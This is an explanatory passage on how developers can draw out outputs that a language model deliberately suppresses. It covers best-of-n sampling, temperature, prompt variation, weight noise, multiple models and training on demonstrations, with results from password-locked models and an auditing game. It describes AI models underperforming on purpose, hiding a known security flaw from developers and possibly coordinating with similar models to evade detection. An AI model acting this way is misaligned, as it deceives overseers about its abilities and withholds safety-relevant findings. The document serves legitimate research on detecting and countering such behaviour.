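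They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferred and rejected solutions chosen from 2 or 16 samples per problem. The 16-sample version took five times as long to process and scored slightly lower on average (20.7% against 21.7%). They attribute the lower score to the lucky guesses that a larger search finds, but the training sets also differed in size and difficulty. In the BroRL experiments, by contrast, larger groups helped slightly, so more samples do not always harm training.

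False passes are more dangerous when training repeats the loop, because the model then learns from them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to discover new knowledge, shows that if the rate of false passes stays fixed while genuine new results become rarer, most of what the loop keeps will eventually be invalid. When the model suppresses the output being searched for, genuine results are rare from the start.

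Scorer error can also make suppressed outputs look more common than they are. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and used a language model to judge them. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one flagged answer for 63% of the requests. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that on at least some models, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer with Olmo 3 7B. Still, counts of rare outputs at this scale depend on error rates that few people have measured.

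### Ranking errors at large n

The examples so far use a scorer that accepts or rejects each output. When best-of-n uses a reward model's ranking instead, a larger n makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate a bad output.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out when this makes best-of-n worse. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, and both follow bell curves. Accuracy rises with n at first and later falls, because the most overrated wrong answers eventually outscore the best right ones. The turning point is roughly

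n* = exp(D²/(2S²)),

where D is the difference between the average scores and S the difference between the standard deviations. With D = 2 and S = 0.5, n* is about 3,000. With D = 1 it is only about 7, so small differences between scorers can move the turning point a long way.

This formula compares equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it is too favourable when right answers are rare. With p = 10⁻⁵ and 300,000 samples, there are about three right answers and almost 300,000 wrong ones. Even if their scores are equally spread out, the typical right answer has to score nearly four standard deviations above the typical wrong one for a right answer to have about an even chance of ranking first.

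Experiments with smaller n often show little harm. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a model that reads images to pick the best of several generated pictures. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at 32 samples. On the hard prompts it rose until about 120 samples and then levelled off. Accuracy fell only on prompts with new objects, where it peaked at 20 samples and was 0.6 points lower at 32.

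Such results can't show what happens in a search thousands of times larger. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the effect of one more sample depends mainly on the true quality of outputs near the top 1/N of scores. A pool of scored outputs can therefore show how best-of-n performs only for n up to the size of the pool. To learn whether a reward model still works at a million samples, the developer would have to draw about a million and check the highest-scoring ones without relying on the reward model.

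## What makes a suppressed output easier to sample?

Drawing more samples from the same model is only one way to find a rare output. A developer can also take some of the samples from another source. If a fraction e of the samples comes from a source that produces a hit with probability q, the hit probability of the mixture is at least

e × q,

even if the model itself never produces a hit. With e = 0.01 and q = 0.05, this is one in 2,000, so about 6,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one hit. At the last section's illustrative price of 10 cents per sample, they cost $600. If the model's own hit probability were 10⁻⁹, the same chance without the second source would cost $300 million.

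A developer who knew how good the source was would draw every sample from it and need only 60. But developers usually don't know which source will work, so it makes sense to mix them. If they divide the samples evenly among 20 sources, they need at most 20 times as many as they would using the best source alone. That increase is small when the number of samples needed varies between sources by factors of thousands or millions.

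Some sources are the same model under altered conditions, such as a higher temperature, a new prompt or random changes to its weights. The model may suppress the output under those conditions too, and then q is as small as p. Other models and human experts may not suppress the output, but they may be unable to produce it.

A capability test can stop once it finds a hit, but training also has to use it. GRPO and similar methods estimate an average over the model's own outputs, so a statistically exact version would weight each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixture. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the mixture's hit probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴, hits get an average weight of about 1/500. This cancels the 500-fold increase in how often they appear, so the average update doesn't change. Fine-tuning directly on the hits, as in expert iteration, avoids this because every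 hit gets full weight.

### Temperature and truncation

To choose a token, a language model computes a score for every possible token, divides the scores by the temperature, T, and converts the results to probabilities. If the odds of one token against another are r at T = 1, they become r^(1/T) at temperature T.

| Odds at T = 1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻² |
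| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns odds of one in a million into one in a thousand. Temperatures below 1, which developers often use because the text comes out cleaner, make rare outputs even rarer.

A high temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Suppose that at each step a model gives one sensible token a probability of 99.9% and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 100,000 nonsensical ones. At T = 2, each step has a 91% chance of producing nonsense. At T = 1.2, that chance is only 2%, but a 100-token output has a 12% chance of containing no nonsense, compared with 90% at T = 1. Since T = 1.2 improves one-in-a-million odds only tenfold, the net gain is about 30% if a hit requires every token to be sensible. For longer outputs, the higher temperature would make a hit less likely.

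The developer could raise the temperature for only the tokens where the model decides whether to reveal the output, but would have to know which tokens those are. If the model has already decided in its reasoning to keep the security flaw secret, raising the temperature for the final answer would help little, because temperature makes the choice among tokens more random without changing the computation that scored them. The odds of mentioning the flaw might then be 10⁻¹², and T = 2 would raise them only to 10⁻⁶.

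Shlegeris and Stastny's analysis for Redwood Research expects a high temperature to help when good and bad outputs are similar, such as a correct program and one with a single wrong comparison operator.

Many systems also truncate the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and discards the rest. A one-in-a-million token then usually has a probability of exactly zero, so it will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Jang and colleagues used this threshold with a temperature of 0.6 in some of their tests. These settings are reasonable for measuring ordinary performance, but a developer searching for suppressed outputs should turn truncation off.

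Developers can also add an exploration bonus during training, an extra reward for rare actions. Brown and colleagues point out that a model could collect the bonus by adding random strings to its usual poor answers. The bonus therefore works best when the developer can tell real exploration from noise.

### Changing the prompt

A new prompt can change p far more than a moderate rise in temperature, as the reworded harmful requests in the last section showed. A new prompt helps most when suppression depends on what the model believes about its situation. Brown and colleagues describe a model that underperforms only if it thinks the year is 2027 or later. A developer could bring this out by varying the apparent date. To detect underperformance, Greenblatt suggests in his notes for Redwood Research that developers present safety research as capabilities research and check whether performance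 changes. The same change could also produce the missing outputs.

The developer has to vary the feature that the suppression depends on, which may be hard to guess. Taylor and colleagues tested this in an auditing game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that underperformed by imitating the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many kinds of task unless the prompt contained a password, while Oak did it only on computer-security puzzles that required tools. The other three models were honest, but two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tasks.

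In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It relied heavily on prompts, including worked examples and 16 other instructions, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. These prompts raised Cedar's scores less than they raised the scores of two honest models, and the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

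The feature that unlocks a model can be arbitrary. Oak underperformed when the prompt described its tools with the usual four-space indentation, and scored 13 percentage points higher with two-space indentation. If the blue team had chosen the indentation for each sample at random from four widths, including two spaces, about a quarter of its samples would have come from the unlocked model. Cedar's password was a meaningless string of tokens that no one would include by chance, so e was effectively zero.

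### Supplying part of the answer

If the unlikely step comes early in an output, the developer can write that step and let the model continue. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of examining the file that contains a flaw, but a 50% chance of producing a working attack once it does. If the developer starts the model's answer at that point, q = 0.5.

People find it hard to write a complete reasoning trace for a modern model, so Greenblatt suggests that they edit small parts of the model's own attempts or rate individual subtasks. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest inserting passages of good reasoning into the model's text. For cases where the developer already knows the right answer, they also suggest using it to produce reasoning that leads to that answer, then training the model on that reasoning. They caution that such reasoning may be a poor guide to finding an answer the model doesn't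 know.

These methods require the developer to know the step that the model leaves out. They are useful for mathematics problems with an answer key, but they can't reveal a flaw that only the model has detected. The model may also detect that it didn't write part of the text. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could infer from this that it is being trained, perform well in those cases and keep underperforming elsewhere.

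### Noise in the weights

A developer can also add random numbers to a model's weights, hoping to disrupt the suppression before destroying the skill. Jang and colleagues tried this on their model that wrote faulty programs whenever it saw the name of a safety-testing package. They tested 31 noise levels, including zero, with three random seeds. Accuracy fell steadily as noise increased when the package name was absent, but when the name was present, accuracy rose at intermediate noise levels before collapsing.

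Their set-up probably favours the method. They added noise only to the adapter, a small set of extra weights used for fine-tuning, which is the part of the model most likely to contain the lock. If a model learned to suppress outputs during its main training, the developer would not know which weights to disturb.

Taylor and colleagues found a weaker effect when they tried noise after the auditing game. For each model and task, they divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 elsewhere. Because the ratio uses the best of several uncertain results, it tends to exceed 1 even when noise has no effect, so the evidence for an effect is the small difference between the two averages. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that underperformed only because a prompt told them to.

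Average accuracy may understate how much noise helps a search. Suppose one noisy copy in 100 stops suppressing the output and succeeds in 5% of its attempts. This would barely change the average accuracy, but it gives the mixture from the opening example. Drawing 60 samples from each copy would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Shlegeris and Stastny report that the first attempts to counter suppression with noise had negative results, but they consider the method easy enough to be worth trying. They think it would be most valuable if it made a model reveal a secret it was considering but withholding. Both sets of experiments measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, so neither tested this.

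### Several models searching together

Greenblatt proposes drawing samples from several different models and training all of them on the best output any of them finds. Suppose five models each supply a fifth of the samples. If one model has a hit probability of 10⁻³, the mixture has a hit probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, so 15,000 samples give a 95% chance of a hit even if the other four models never produce one.

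To defeat this method, all the models have to avoid the same outputs. Greenblatt adds that whenever training weakened the suppression, the models would also have to agree on a new set of outputs to avoid. Agreeing is difficult when the choice is arbitrary. In the earlier example of a research problem with ten plausible approaches, a model picks one and never tries the others. If each model picks at random, the chance that at least one picks the best approach is 41% with five models and 88% with 20.

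Shlegeris and Stastny expect groups of models to be much less useful when it is clear which outputs to avoid. If all five models know about the secret flaw and have the same reason to hide it, each can leave it out without any agreement between them. Models built by one developer may well have similar knowledge and aims. Brown and colleagues add that models may be able to coordinate without communicating if they know they are similar. There is little evidence on how strong this effect would be, and Greenblatt lists the value of using several models as an open question.

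### Training on demonstrations

Demonstrations are good outputs written by people or other models. Fine-tuning the model on them raises their probability directly, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the model to produce a good output itself.

Examples of the suppressed output can come from a trusted model, meaning one that the developer is confident has no hidden aims. The trusted model will often be weaker than the model under suspicion, but best-of-n can make up some of the difference. If the trusted model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including a solution. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest training the suspect model to imitate these best-of-n outputs, a process called distillation. The trusted model then has to produce a solution at a rate of roughly 1/n or more, but it isn't deliberately avoiding solutions as the suspect model may be. If the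 trusted model would find a solution only once in a billion attempts, distillation won't help.

Jang and colleagues did something similar on BigCodeBench, fine-tuning their locked 14-billion-parameter models on selected high-performing programs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The weakly locked version recovered in about 80 training steps, and the strongly locked version, which had resisted reinforcement learning, recovered in about 100. Both then performed as well with the cue as without it. Selected outputs from a smaller model were enough to restore the larger model's skill, at least on this task.

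On the biology test with a simulated search tool, recovery took only about 10 steps. The training data contained 2,560 examples of good tool use, and a random half of them carried the tag that made the model underperform. With the search tool, the model's accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98%, the level that the ordinary model had reached through reinforcement learning. The training also improved the model's performance on a separate virology test, where it reached its original level within 60 steps.

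Jang and colleagues describe these experiments as a basic check, since a developer may not have such good examples for the abilities that matter most. The biology demonstrations also included the exact tag that triggered the underperformance. A developer who didn't know the trigger might leave it out of the training data.

### Results from a single demonstration

In the second phase of the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team another 80 person-hours and allowed it to train the models. For a given task, the team took one transcript in which a Claude Opus model solved a problem, fine-tuned the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version that scored best. Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was underperforming from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's security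 puzzles, but when the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice test MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

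A demonstration can also improve a model that is not suppressing any outputs. The blue team's method raised one such model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. At tic-tac-toe, most models scored nearly perfectly after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak's 35-point gain also exceeded the 13 points it gained from its password. The demonstration may have taught Oak something new, or the password may not have unlocked its full ability.

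This uncertainty matters little to a developer who only wants the model to do the task well, but more in a test of what the model could already do, because the result may include skills the model learned from the demonstration. Even with training, the blue team judged only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train directly on the tasks they want to test.

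Such training isn't always practical. Taylor and colleagues note that another model's demonstrations could disrupt a reasoning model's own style of thinking, and that nobody may be able to write an ideal answer to an open-ended research question. The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies had used it to recover hidden skills, but here it improved none of the models.

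### Can a model learn more than the demonstrations show?

The main objection to training on demonstrations is that it guarantees only the level of performance they contain. Shlegeris and Stastny give the example of a developer who trains a chess model on grandmasters' moves. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster afterwards, it probably couldn't play at that level before, but if it plays as well as one, it may have been capable of playing much better, and the developer can't tell this from the training.

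The guarantee also depends on whether the model can imitate the demonstrations. For example, a model might be able to break into a computer using a method that suits it but that no human would use. If the developer trains it on human attacks, it may fail to copy them and appear less capable than it is. Shlegeris and Stastny note that a model could hold back specifically on such methods.

Greenblatt and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they trained locked models on solutions from the weaker Llama 7B. The models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password. They suggest that copying all of the weaker model's mistakes was too hard for the models. They add that the gap weakens the conclusions of some real capability tests, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which involved fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier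 Claude model.

In reply, Shlegeris and Stastny argue that demonstrations may improve a model beyond the performance they guarantee. A model can match the demonstrations only if something changes in the process that made it hold back. If the model was following a general decision to underperform, the change may spread to other tasks. It may also lead the model to try better outputs than it was shown. Reinforcement learning could then reward those outputs, possibly starting the cascade described earlier.

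Alternatively, the model may learn to treat the demonstrated task as an exception. It can't look up its training examples, so it would have to recognise from each new prompt whether the demonstrations covered that kind of case. Shlegeris and Stastny expect this to be easier when the demonstrations are clearly worse than the model's own best work, or when the model can tell that it didn't write them. Both are likely when the demonstrations come from a weak trusted model.

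In the auditing game, demonstrating one task sometimes raised a model's scores on others. One science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. A reasoning demonstration raised Oak's score on reasoning problems by 7 points but did not improve its score on the security puzzles. Cedar had been holding back on the science task, whereas Oak had been doing the reasoning task honestly. Developers therefore need demonstrations of the suppressed task itself, or of one that the model suppresses for the same reason.

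A varied set of demonstrations is more likely to include at least one ability that the model is hiding. Suppose a model hides 100 abilities and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing in the training data. The chance that at least one appears is 99.4%. If learning to show one ability made the model show the rest, the developer would not need to know in advance what it was hiding. If each ability stayed hidden until a demonstration covered it, the training would reveal about five.

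Restored performance doesn't prove that a model has lost its tendency to underperform. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* examines fine-tuning for models whose reasoning developers cannot read. Some of its models underperformed because of instructions in their system prompt, the text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning restored their performance mainly by weakening their ability to follow the system prompt, without giving them any real aversion to underperforming. The researchers would have preferred models trained to underperform, but struggled to build ones whose underperformance withstood even weak countermeasures.

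The developer has no demonstration for the secret security flaw, because only the model knows about it. The closest substitute is to train the model on other flaws, either publicly known or planted for the purpose. If this started a cascade, the model might reveal the secret flaw too. But a model that knows which flaws are public could learn to report only those. Planted flaws are a better test if the model can't tell them from flaws that only it has noticed.
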